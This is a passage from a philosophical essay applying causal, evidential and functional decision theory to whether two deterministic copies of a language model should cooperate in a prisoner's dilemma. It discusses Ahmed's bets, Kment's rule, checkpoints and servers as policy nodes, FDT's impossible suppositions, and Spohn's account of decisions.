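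Gallow (2022) tries to avoid both problems in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. He argues that if we hold fixed everything causally independent of your choice, it seems true that a different choice would have broken no laws and left the universe's initial conditions the same. The facts causally independent of copy 1's choice include the weights and copy 2's answer, so this reading also leaves copy 2 unchanged. The main theories of what would have happened therefore support local surgery, unless we add the assumption that copy 1's hardware works, but they don't show that such suppositions are a good guide to action.

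### Betting on one's own past

Arif Ahmed devised bets in which they seem to be a bad guide. In the version that Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses, you are certain that determinism is true and must either raise your arm or keep it down. Your payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you keep it down:

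| | Past and laws guarantee arm down | Past and laws do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep arm down** | $1 | −$10 |

Your choice has no influence on yesterday or on the laws. If p is your probability for the first column, CDT values raising your arm at 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and keeping it down at p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. CDT therefore favors raising it by $9, whatever p is. But you know that you will win $1 if you keep your arm down and lose $1 if you raise it, since raising it means the past and laws did not guarantee that you would keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that you should keep it down.

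The game between deterministic copies has the same form as Ahmed's bet, because copy 2's answer shows what the weights do. Defecting is better by one point whichever weights the copies have, yet if nothing malfunctions, a copy gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. Anyone who keeps their arm down in Ahmed's bet therefore has a reason to cooperate here, even without believing that copy 1 affects copy 2.

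Ahmed's other bet is about the laws. You are confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, and you get 1 for saying something true and 0 for saying something false. Surely you should affirm the theory, but CDT with small miracles never ranks affirming above denying, however confident you are. Suppose the theory is true and you deny it. On Lewis's account, if you had affirmed it, a small miracle would have occurred and the theory would have been false, so you would still have got 0. If you truly affirm it, then by the same reasoning a denial would also have been true, so you would have got 1 either way.

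Local surgery produces a similar result with one copy and no twin. Suppose a deterministic instance must output either "This is what my weights output here" or "This is not what my weights output here", and gets 1 if the sentence is true. When the instance runs normally, the first sentence is always true and the second always false. Let p be the probability that the weights produce the first sentence. If we set the output to the first sentence, it is true exactly when the weights would have produced it, so the expected payoff is p. If we set the output to the second, it is also true exactly when the weights would have produced the first, so the expected payoff is again p. Under local surgery, the instance should therefore be indifferent between a sentence that is bound to be true and one that is bound to be false.

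Keeping the laws fixed, as Dorr does, solves both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment shows that it fails on a variant. In this variant, the payoff depends on whether the laws and yesterday's *actual* state together guarantee that you keep your arm down. With the laws fixed, yesterday would have been slightly different if you had raised your arm. But the proposition you bet on is about yesterday's actual state, so its truth value would have been the same. Raising your arm is therefore again the right choice under CDT.

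*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) offers another defense of CDT. It treats the laws as predictors and uses the fact that an agent's probabilities can depend on its decision. In the game between copies, this dependence alone would not change CDT's verdict, because defecting is one point better whatever the probability that copy 2 cooperates.

### Leaving out impossible outcomes

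In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) try to keep CDT and still get Ahmed's first bet right. In their example, Simone is 99% sure of a claim about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, the laws guarantee that she will not bet. The bet looks excellent according to CDT, but she can only lose $10 by betting. Sandgren and Williamson think she should ignore the possibility of winning, because she could win only if the laws were different.

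Their *selective* causal decision theory removes every combination of act and state that the agent believes would violate the laws, rescales the probabilities of the remaining states for each act, and then calculates causal expected utility as usual. If we remove the mismatches in the copies' game, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.

It is less clear that copy 1 is entitled to remove the mismatches from its calculation. A lone defection would not break a law of nature, because a hardware fault could cause one. Sandgren and Williamson discuss an agent who is only 99% sure of what the past determines. They consider letting the agent ignore an outcome if it is certain, is highly confident, or knows that the outcome would violate the laws. Under the first standard, a copy in a real data center should keep the mismatches in its calculation and defect. Under the second, it could cooperate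 if it trusted its hardware enough. They don't choose between the standards. They hope that the selective theory still favors taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

Some causal decision theorists say instead that Ahmed's bets are not decisions. James Joyce's version of this reply is that if you describe a problem so that each state allows only one act, you can find out what you will do but can't choose it. This needn't apply to every act of a deterministic agent, since you can decide whether to take an umbrella by thinking about rain, without mentioning whatever determines your choice. But in the copies' game the payoff depends on what the weights determine, so by Joyce's standard copy 1 seems to have no decision to make.

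Sandgren and Williamson answer with a bet on three hypotheses about the past. If the first is true, you will take act 2 and win $100; if the second, you will take act 1 and lose $100; if the third, you will take act 1 and win $200. Barbara is practically certain of the second hypothesis and Ian of the third. Barbara should take act 2 and Ian act 1, but if neither faces a decision, we can't advise them. Likewise, if an operator wants to know how a deterministic copy should act in such games, it doesn't help to say that the copy isn't deciding anything.

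Kment raises a further problem for Joyce, who holds that an agent unsure about determinism should consider only the case in which it is false. Suppose a bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise, while a bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. Kment argues that, by Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly certain of determinism should bet against it.

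### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment's own theory starts from a principle much like the fourth premise: when you decide, you should hold fixed the facts that your decision does not causally affect. These include the past, the laws and some later events. For copy 1, they include the weights, the prompt and whatever copy 2 does.

An act is then as good as its outcome in a world where you perform it and all the facts it doesn't affect are as they actually are. If the weights defect, there is no such world in which copy 1 cooperates. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. If cooperating is compatible with them, the weights cooperate, so copy 2 does too and copy 1 gets a payoff of 1. If defecting is compatible with them, both copies defect and copy 1 gets 0. Copy 1 should therefore cooperate, and it can conclude this by evaluating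 its own act, without any intervention on the policy.

Kment proves that his rule agrees with EDT when you are certain that the unaffected facts determine your act, and with CDT when you are certain that they do not. If you are unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average of its evidential and causal values. The weight on the evidential value is the probability that the unaffected facts determine your act, given that they are compatible with the act being evaluated.

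Suppose copy 1 considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the copies are deterministic, with weights that are equally likely to make them cooperate or defect, or a truly random process makes each copy cooperate half the time. Cooperating is possible in the random case and in half of the deterministic cases. Given that it is possible, the chance that the copies are deterministic is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The value of cooperating is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. By the same steps, the value of defecting is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so copy 1 should defect. It should cooperate only if it is initially more than two thirds sure that the copies are deterministic.

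Kment's rule also agrees with EDT when the temperature is above zero, provided nothing else can interfere. The starting state of the pseudo-random generator is a fact about the past, like the weights and the prompt, and together these facts determine the output. If copy 1 considers the 90% and 10% weights equally likely, it should cooperate, since the evidential value is 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting. If a truly random device replaces the generator, every observable frequency stays the same, but Kment's rule then agrees with CDT, and copy 1 should defect.

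Critics can also object that Kment has to reject the dominance principle behind CDT's usual argument for taking both boxes. Under this principle, if one act is better than another in every state, and neither act influences the state, one should choose the better act. Kment points out that the principle also gives the wrong answer in Ahmed's first bet. He keeps a restricted version, which adds the condition that each state must have the same probability whichever of the two acts we assume to be possible. Deterministic copies fail that condition, because the weights are certain to cooperate if cooperating is possible and certain to defect if defecting is possible.

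Another example shows how far the rule can depart from ordinary betting. Suppose a deterministic theory is 70% likely to be true. There is a 60% chance that it is true and guarantees you will deny it, and a 10% chance that it is true and guarantees you will affirm it. In the other 30% of cases it is false and you could do either. You get 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. You can affirm the theory only if it is false or guarantees that you affirm it, so affirming is worth 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. You can deny it only if it is false or guarantees that you deny it, so denying is worth 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Denying is therefore the better option under the rule. Kment finds it plausible on reflection that you should deny a theory you think is probably true, but not everyone will.

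The most important objection for machines is that Kment's rule is discontinuous. In one version of Newcomb's problem, you are 99% sure that the prediction is right and think the closed box is equally likely to be empty or to contain $1,000,000. Suppose you are certain that earlier facts give one of your acts a 99.99% chance but don't determine which one you take. The rule then assigns $500,000 to taking one box and $501,000 to taking both. If you become certain that earlier facts do determine your act, these values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the rule depends on your probability for the money *given that an act is possible*, which also jumps. This explains the discontinuity but doesn't make it easier to accept.

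For two copies at temperature zero, the jump would depend on physics. If stray particles strike chips by pure chance, the facts before a run never fully determine its output. A copy that is certain of this, and considers the two kinds of weights equally likely, should value cooperating at about 0 and defecting at about 1, even if a fault occurs only once in a trillion runs. If physics is fully deterministic and the copy is certain of that, it should value cooperating at about 1 and defecting at about 0.

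## What the policy node stands for

Setting the shared policy made cooperation the better choice because one node, Π, had an arrow to each copy's output. Π could stand for several things in a real computer system, and changing some of them would change only one copy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model must specify how to set and how to measure every variable. An informal description makes both obvious for most variables in decision problems, such as which box a person takes, but not for a policy. Different ways of setting the policy lead to different verdicts in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

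### The weights loaded for one instance

The two graphs that MacDermott and colleagues draw for the twins correspond to two ways of setting a twin's policy. One way is to change the physical result of compiling the source code for that twin alone. This is the *physical* notion of causation, used in Pearl's theory. The other way is to suppose that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both twins. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as an intervention on an abstract, "logical" variable, and they call a graph with such variables a *logical-causal* model.

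For a language model, the step that corresponds to compiling is loading. Training ends with a *checkpoint*, a file that stores the weights. A server copies the file into the memory of its chips and answers requests from there. Call the checkpoint K, and call the weights in memory L1 for copy 1 and L2 for copy 2. If the copies are deterministic and run on separate servers, then

L1 := K

L2 := K

A1 := the output of L1 on x

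A2 := the output of L2 on x

An operator could overwrite L1 with weights that cooperate on x or with weights that defect, and copy 2 would still answer from L2. If copy 2 cooperates with probability q, the defecting weights earn copy 1 one point more for any q, as under local surgery. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation. Their classification includes an *updateless* version of CDT, in which an agent picks the decision rule with the best causal effects without conditioning on what it has observed. This agent still defects in the twin game because its policy has no causal effect on its twin's.

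The verdict changes if both conversations reach the same server. A server usually answers many conversations from one set of weights in memory, so L1 and L2 are then a single object, and overwriting it changes both copies. Copy 1 gets 1 if the new weights cooperate and 0 if they defect. A program called a load balancer normally picks the server for each conversation, and neither copy can see the result. Suppose copy 1 gives probability s to sharing its loaded weights with copy 2. Then

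E[U1 | do(L1 = cooperating weights)] = 2(s + (1 − s)q) − 1

E[U1 | do(L1 = defecting weights)] = 2(1 − s)q

The difference is 2s − 1, so copy 1 should cooperate if s is above one half. With 20 servers and random assignment, s is 0.05, and defecting is better by 0.9. If the operator switches off 19 of the servers overnight, s is 1 during that time, and cooperating is better by 1.

It is hard to believe that a rational choice depends on whether one server or two hold the weights. The prompt, the payoffs, the model's reasoning and its answer are the same by day and by night. A causal decision theorist could point out that causal structure often matters to a choice even when the chooser cannot see it, but here copy 1's decision does not change the weights in memory, because a run only reads them. Someone who judges acts by their effects should therefore look at A1, where defection is better both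 by day and by night. Someone who judges policies because the copies share one has no reason to care which chip stores it. The example therefore counts against treating L1 as the thing an agent chooses, but it does not settle whether to judge acts or policies.

Hardware does matter to a causal decision theorist in a related case. Suppose the server notices that two requests are identical, runs the model once and sends the answer to both conversations. The causal graph then has a single output O, with an arrow to each conversation's answer. Setting O to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 1 and setting it to "defect" gives 0, so even an agent that intervenes on its own output should cooperate. If the server instead runs the model twice and gets the same answer both times, that agent should defect. A causal decision theorist would say the cases differ because the agent's output causes the other answer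 in the first case and only matches it in the second. A critic would reply that two runs that cannot differ are equivalent to one, and that whether the server reuses an answer should not change the agent's choice any more than the number of servers should.

### The file that all the copies come from

Replacing the checkpoint and restarting the servers changes every copy, so the payoffs are those of the policy-level intervention. This is ordinary physical causation, because each server loads the new file from storage into memory. A causal decision theorist can accept these payoffs and still deny that an instance in mid-conversation chooses what the file contains.

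Experimenters can measure these effects. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomized trial for updateless CDT, in which an outsider randomly assigns decision rules, rather than acts, to the agents being studied. For model copies, an engineer would prepare one checkpoint that cooperates on x and one that defects, toss a coin before each game to choose between them, load the chosen checkpoint for both players, and record the payoffs. Copy 1's average payoff would be 1 with the cooperating checkpoint and 0 with the defecting one.

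The result depends on how many copies each coin toss covers. If the engineer tosses a separate coin for each copy, copy 1's opponent cooperates half the time, whichever decision rule copy 1 gets. A cooperating copy then averages a payoff of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a defecting copy averages 1. A trial with one coin per pair measures the effect of K, while a trial with one coin per copy measures the effect of L1. Vaccine researchers face a similar choice between randomizing individuals and randomizing whole villages, since one person's vaccination can protect the neighbors.

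Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, tries to justify cooperation from physical causes alone, and so has to specify which physical object the policy node stands for. Barnett proposes the earliest physical thing that faithfully *implements* the agent's decision procedure. Determining what the agent will do is not enough, because if the universe is deterministic, its initial state does that without implementing the procedure, and no agent can influence that state. The implementation can be in any medium, including a code file or pseudocode on a napkin, provided that a causal chain leads from it to the running system.

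What the policy node stands for can determine whether two systems should cooperate, as two examples show. In the first, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students who never make mistakes each build a system that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node and both systems are downstream of it, so they should cooperate with each other. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students, who do not talk to each other, happen to build systems with the same algorithm. The instruction implements nothing, so each system has its own policy node. Changing one student's design would not change the other's, so the systems should defect.

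The checkpoint is the obvious counterpart of the whiteboard, but model training allows a case between the two stories. Suppose a lab trains a model twice, with the same data, code, random seeds and deterministic routines, and gets two bit-identical files. Copy 1 runs one file and copy 2 runs the other. Replacing one file doesn't change the other, and neither the code nor the data implements the finished policy, so by Barnett's proposal each copy has its own policy node and should defect. But Barnett's discussion of the whiteboards also describes the node as the earliest configuration of particles that *completely determines* the policy. The training code and data together determine the policy of both copies, so on that wording the copies should cooperate. The wording that requires implementation fits Barnett's reason for excluding the initial state of the universe better. But it makes the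 choice depend on how a file was produced, which has no more effect on either copy's run than the choice of server does.

### Which replacement?

To test what happens if the model cooperates on x, an engineer must load a particular file, and many different files would make it cooperate on x. Spirtes and Scheines describe the general problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using a made-up medical case. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each can be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one is high. In their example, about 48% of the population has heart disease. A treatment that produces medium cholesterol through high LDL raises that to 80%, while one that works through high HDL lowers it to 10%. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an *ambiguous* manipulation.

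They then change the example so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Both ways of reaching medium cholesterol now give a rate of 30%, so the effect on heart disease is no longer ambiguous. The effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, still is. Whether an intervention is defined precisely enough can therefore depend on which effect is being studied.

The ambiguity about which weights implement a policy is harmless. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits. The copies' outputs depend on the weights only through the policy, so apart from rounding errors, it makes no difference which of these weight files the engineer loads.

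It can matter a lot whether the policy node stands for the whole policy or only for the rule at one prompt. Suppose the present file defects in every prisoner's dilemma. One replacement cooperates on x and is otherwise unchanged. Another cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma, including those against strangers who always defect. If copy 1 plays its twin once and such strangers three times, the present file earns 0 in total, the narrow replacement earns 1, and the broad one earns 1 − 3 = −2. Making the model cooperate on x raises the payoff from the twin game by 1 in either case, but its effect on the total is ambiguous, since the total rises by 1 with the narrow replacement and falls by 2 with the broad one.

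Weights have no separate entry for each prompt, so training that changes the answer to one prompt tends to change the answers to others. A trial with two checkpoints therefore measures the effect of the engineer's training method. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomized trial would not reveal that an effect depends on how the change is made. They think it more honest to give the whole range of possible effects, to put probabilities on the underlying variables, or to answer "can't tell".

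Researchers on causal abstraction, who study when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one, face the same problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that several interventions on the detailed model may match one intervention on the simple model. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers defining the effect of an ambiguous intervention as the smallest or largest value it could have, but rejects both as somewhat arbitrary. It instead uses a soft intervention, a probability distribution over the matching detailed interventions. For the copies, that could mean averaging over the files that a training method tends to produce. If the method produces the narrow file 80% of the time and the broad one 20%, making the model cooperate on x has an expected total value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. The expected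 value is negative if the method produces the broad file more than a third of the time.

An intervention that changed Π(x) without changing the rest of the policy would avoid these problems. Nobody can carry it out reliably on a trained network, but a decision theorist might still define it.

### The output of an abstract function

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a causal graph needs nodes for the results of computations. In his example, a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. They came from the same factory, which is a common cause of their physical states. You know those states completely, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

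With the physical states known, an ordinary causal graph contains nothing that could correlate the two screens, so it implies a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia will show 669,186 and the one on Neptune 669,168, which nobody would believe. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents our ignorance about arithmetic, which follows the same rules of dependence and independence as ignorance about ordinary causes. He stresses that he is not claiming numbers exist somewhere and act on calculators. Once you know the product, from any source, the screens are independent again except for faults.

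The same is true of two model copies. Their answers are independent for an observer who knows what the weights do on x. But someone who only has the checkpoint usually can't tell what the model does on x without running it. Even after inspecting the file and both servers' memory, this person should treat one copy's answer as evidence about the other's, because they don't know Π(x), a mathematical fact about the file and the prompt. Yudkowsky's distinction between an algorithm and a computation explains why the node is Π(x) and not Π. "Multiply" is an algorithm, with different outputs for different inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation with a single output.

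People can accept such a diagram for prediction without adopting *timeless decision theory*, the theory of choice that Yudkowsky builds on it. Under that theory, an agent represents its own decision as the output of an abstract computation and chooses as if it were setting that output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, develop the same idea. Their formula is the one for CDT, with the act replaced by a variable for what the decision function returns on the agent's present inputs. They express the difference in terms of types and tokens: a CDT agent intervenes on one particular act, and an FDT agent on the general type of which that act is an example. (They say that they actually prefer a version in which agents choose whole policies. The twin game comes out the same either way.)

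Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe copying the display of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a physical link. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built calculators, the calculators would still depend on the same sums.

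Under FDT, copy 1 should cooperate regardless of which servers the copies run on or whether one lab trained the same file twice, because the function is the same in all these cases. The table shows which copies change in each case, for three ways of setting copy 1's policy. Copy 1 should cooperate if both change and defect if only copy 1 changes.

| Copy 2 runs on | Overwrite copy 1's loaded weights | Replace copy 1's checkpoint | Set the function's output on x |
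|---|---|---|---|
| The same server | Both | Both | Both |
| Another server, from the same file | Copy 1 only | Both | Both |
| An identical file from a second training run | Copy 1 only | Copy 1 only | Both |
| A rounded version of the same file | Copy 1 only | Both | Unclear |

The situation in the last row is common because operators often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory. The rounded weights come from the checkpoint, so replacing the checkpoint and repeating the rounding changes both copies. But the rounded model computes a different function from the original, even if the two agree on almost every prompt, so a rule that applies only where the *same* function runs would not cover it. For a predictor that only approximates an agent's computation, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the approximation. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects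 that causal networks are the wrong tool for uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics.

### Supposing that a function returns what it does not

Suppose the copies' function in fact cooperates on x. Under FDT, copy 1 must still work out what would happen if the function defected on x. But a function that defects on x is a different function, so copy 1 has to suppose something impossible, like 678 × 987 being 669,168 instead of 669,186.

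Barnett argues that this makes the theory unusable as it stands. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. So if the function cooperates, supposing that it defects implies both that copy 1 gets 0 and that copy 1 gets 1,000. An agent that judged its options by what logically follows from them could then prove that defecting beats cooperating.

The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* treats the function's output as a node, replaces its value and follows the arrows, instead of using proof. This gives 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, with no explosion of consequences. The difficulty is in drawing the arrows, which requires specifying what else would be different if the function returned something else. For example, would the rounded model's answer change, or the same model's answer to a prompt with a different date? Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and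 concede that they can't say how to construct it. They call finding such dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem of impossible suppositions "technical rather than philosophical", because people already handle them. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. They can do this because they don't know which is impossible, and an instance that has not finished deliberating is in a similar position. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an FDT agent who is nearly certain of her choice before she makes it and still compares both options. Ignorance does little to explain how she can do this, and she needs a way to evaluate a supposition that she is almost sure is impossible.

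Yudkowsky replies that causal decision theorists suppose something impossible too. He imagines Andy, a software agent playing Newcomb's problem. At 7 a.m. a predictor copies Andy and simulates the copy to decide how to fill the boxes, and at 8 a.m. Andy chooses. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand such games and always infers correctly from the player's choice what the boxes contain. When his own turn comes, Bob uses a different graph, in which his choice and the simulation's can differ. Yudkowsky objects that Bob is then imagining one computation with two different results, which Bob can see is impossible. It would be impossible in the same way for only one of the two model copies to defect.

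But a causal decision theorist doesn't have to suppose that one computation has two results. Under local surgery, something other than the computation produces copy 1's output, so Yudkowsky's objection holds only if Bob also assumes that both machines work properly.

Barnett's solution starts from an ambiguity in "the agent's decision function could have returned something else". Suppose the winning lottery number was 17, and consider the sentence "the winning lottery number could have been even". Read *de re*, the sentence is about the number 17 itself, and it is false because 17 could not have been even. Read *de dicto*, it is about whichever number wins, and it is true because an even number could have won. Similarly, the function that the copies run could not have returned anything else on x, but the copies could have run a different function. Barnett prefers the *de dicto* reading because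 its supposition is false but not impossible. On this reading, we hold fixed that both players in the twin game run the same function, whichever one it is.

This reading also fits the intervention do(Π = π), which requires no mapping to differ from itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea and rejected it. An agent would go through a list of candidate decision functions, ask how well it would do with each in place of its own, and imitate the best. But predictors model the agent's actual function, which is the one going through the list. For their predictions to match the candidate's behavior, the agent must imagine that everyone who models its actual function finds it behaving like the candidate, and so must again suppose that a function returns something it does not.

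The objection is strong where nothing physical connects the agent's function to whatever matches it, but weak for copies of one model. If the checkpoint had contained a different function, both copies would have run it, for ordinary causal reasons, and so would any predictor that loaded the same file. This counterfactual doesn't require any function to behave differently from itself. The *de dicto* reading does bring back the ambiguity of replacement, because "a different function" could mean the narrow file or the broad one. Intervening on the output of one fixed function at one prompt avoids this ambiguity, but it supposes something impossible.

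The two interventions also differ in what experiments can show. An engineer can replace a checkpoint and record what follows, but can't make a fixed function return something else. MacDermott and colleagues say that people can often imagine what would happen if every instance of some source code compiled differently, but that nobody has a formal account of how to find this out by observation and experiment. FDT agents therefore can't yet learn what they need to know, even in principle.

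This gap makes no practical difference for two copies of one file, because replacing the file gives 1 and 0, the same values as under FDT. It matters for the lab that trained the same file twice, where a trial that replaces only copy 1's file would favor defection by one point. FDT recommends cooperation in that case, and no experiment of this kind could support that recommendation.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs only observation, an updateless version of EDT in which the agent conditions on its policy. They add that the distinction between physical and logical causes doesn't matter to an evidential decision theorist, because evidence about what one agent does is also evidence about what similar agents do. For the two training runs, a researcher could repeat the double training with many different data sets and let the resulting twins play. Each twin would get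 1 when the shared policy cooperates and 0 when it defects, so an updateless evidential theorist would cooperate. A causal decision theorist would object that copy 1 cannot exploit this correlation, just as no one can exploit the correlation between barometers and storms to change the weather.

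## Whose choice the policy is, and when it is made

Whether to intervene on an output or on the policy depends partly on who is choosing. In the game between copies, three parties could ask what would be best for copy 1: a developer about to release a checkpoint, an overseer who reads copy 1's answer before it counts and can replace it, and copy 1 itself, which has just read the prompt and has to answer.

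### Three choosers

The developer has one file that cooperates on the prompt and another that defects. Both copies will run whichever file she releases, so copy 1 gets a payoff of 1 if she releases the cooperating file and 0 if she releases the other. Her choice comes before either run and causes both answers. Any causal decision theorist in her position would intervene on the policy and release the cooperating file.

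The overseer comes in at the end. Nothing she does to copy 1's answer reaches copy 2. If she replaces "cooperate" with "defect", copy 1 gains a point, going from 1 to 2 if copy 2 cooperates and from −1 to 0 if it defects. Even someone who thinks that copies should cooperate with each other can accept this calculation, because the overseer is not one of the copies. (An overseer who wants the highest total should do the reverse. The two payoffs always add up to the number of copies that cooperate.)

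The best choice depends on how many copies it affects, not on whether the overseer or the developer makes it. If the overseer writes a rule that a program applies to every answer on this prompt, she sets both outputs, and the rule should be "cooperate". If the developer sends a new file only to copy 1's server, it should be a file that makes the copy defect.

Copy 1's answer comes from the ordinary equation, A1 := f(W, X, N1). Copy 1 does not write the file or replace its answer from outside the run. Evaluating its choice by do(A1 = a) therefore treats it as its own overseer, and evaluating it by do(Π = π) treats it as its own developer.

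An earlier repair calculated the payoffs within each causal model and then averaged over the models, which seemed to avoid treating copy 1 as an overseer. Schwarz came to doubt this repair in *IDT again*. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box would be certainly empty in one model and certainly full in the other. But causal modelers normally draw an arrow only where one variable affects the probability of another, and within each of these models the box's contents are the same whatever the prediction. The arrow from the prediction to the box therefore breaks the rule. If we keep the rule, we have a single model in which the contents vary, and there is nothing to average over. Similarly, "the weights cooperate" and "the weights defect" are two values of one variable, W. The choice then has to count as an outside influence after all, and Schwarz finds that hard to believe of an agent who is confident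 that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides.

### The weights come first

Suppose training ended in March and copy 1 reads its prompt in December. If the copies are deterministic, training had already fixed the model's response to that prompt in March, even if nobody had yet run the model on it. Copy 1's thinking in December cannot affect what happened in March. So if an agent can choose only what it can cause, copy 1 cannot choose the policy.

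The argument does not depend on the dates. Even if copy 2 ran a week after copy 1, a causal decision theorist would still hold copy 2's answer fixed, as long as copy 1's answer did not reach copy 2. Anyone who thinks copy 1 chooses the policy has to explain how it does so when its deliberation has no effect on the weights.

### Spohn moves the decision back

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take only one. His argument depends on adding the decision to the usual graph as a variable separate from the act that carries it out.

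Spohn starts with the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, which has three variables: the act, the prediction and the money. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, and there is no arrow between them. No arrow points into the act, because the agent sets it. Taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was. If the graph also had an arrow from the act to the prediction, everyone would agree that the agent should take one box, but that arrow seems to mean that the act causes something in the past. Spohn thinks backward causation is absurd, so he keeps the arrow but gives it another meaning.

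To explain it, he uses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intention at midnight, and the money depends only on that reading. You already know that by noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

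Spohn adds your decision to the graph. If you decide at noon, the decision comes after the reading and influences only whether you drink, so you should decide not to. If you decide before midnight, the decision influences both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then the better choice, because you earn $10,000 and have only a few bad hours. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so you still drink at noon.

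He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. He places the decision before the prediction and makes it a cause of both the prediction and the act. If the prediction matches the decision 99% of the time, deciding on one box has an expected value of $990,000, and deciding on both has an expected value of $11,000. Because all the arrows are ordinary causal ones, an agent who follows CDT decides on one box and then takes it.

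The odd arrow appears when we delete the decision from this graph. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so an arrow between them has to replace the connection through the decision. Spohn always draws it from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came earlier. If it pointed the other way, it would disappear when we cut all arrows into the act, as CDT requires, and the graph would no longer show that the decision influenced the prediction. He calls this act-to-prediction arrow a "shadow arrow", a trace of a common cause that the smaller graph omits.

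### The graph that Eells drew

Ellery Eells had put the agent's intention into the graph thirty years earlier, and he concluded that the agent should take both boxes. He reasoned that if the act and the prediction are correlated and neither causes the other, some other factor must cause both, and that this factor influences the act only through the agent's intention. He therefore drew arrows from the factor to the prediction and to the intention, and another from the intention to the act. Because the agent knows her own intention, she learns nothing more from her act about the hidden factor or the prediction, so she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes.

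Spohn and Eells disagree about one arrow in the causal graph. Spohn has the prediction depend on the intention itself, while Eells has it depend on a cause of the intention. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone who has the desire might as well smoke. But Spohn argues that if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that does not involve smoking, a rational person would neither smoke nor have the desire. Because he recommends smoking in the gene case, he does not count himself an evidential decision theorist.

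Two separate runs of one model fit Eells's graph. The shared weights are the hidden factor, copy 1's deliberation is the intention, and copy 2's answer takes the place of the prediction. Copy 2 does its own deliberating, which copy 1's deliberation does not influence. In an earlier paper on games, Spohn says that players' acts may seem to depend on each other only because they have a common cause. He also says that a rational act is caused by the agent's own state of mind, and the two copies have separate states of mind.

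An operator could, however, set up Spohn's graph for real. The operator would let the model read the prompt and reason until it has written down a decision, then copy the text so far into two conversations and let each continue to its own final answer. The written decision would then cause both answers. If each continuation carries out the decision 95% of the time, deciding to cooperate is worth 2 × 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95 to copy 1, and deciding to defect is worth 0.05. An agent who follows CDT and knows that the text will be copied should decide to cooperate.

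After the split, each continuation is like the person facing the toxin at noon. It would gain a point by defecting, without changing the other continuation's answer. The decision to cooperate is therefore worth 0.95 only if the model does not reconsider it, which is why Spohn needs such a strong notion of being decided.

### Committed all along

When the copies start from separate runs, a shared decision would have to come before either run. Spohn faces the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where people usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. He replies that starting to deliberate in front of the boxes doesn't mean deciding there. Perhaps being rational had committed you to taking one box all along, and you find this out by deliberating. The predictor could have noticed your steady rationality and filled the box accordingly.

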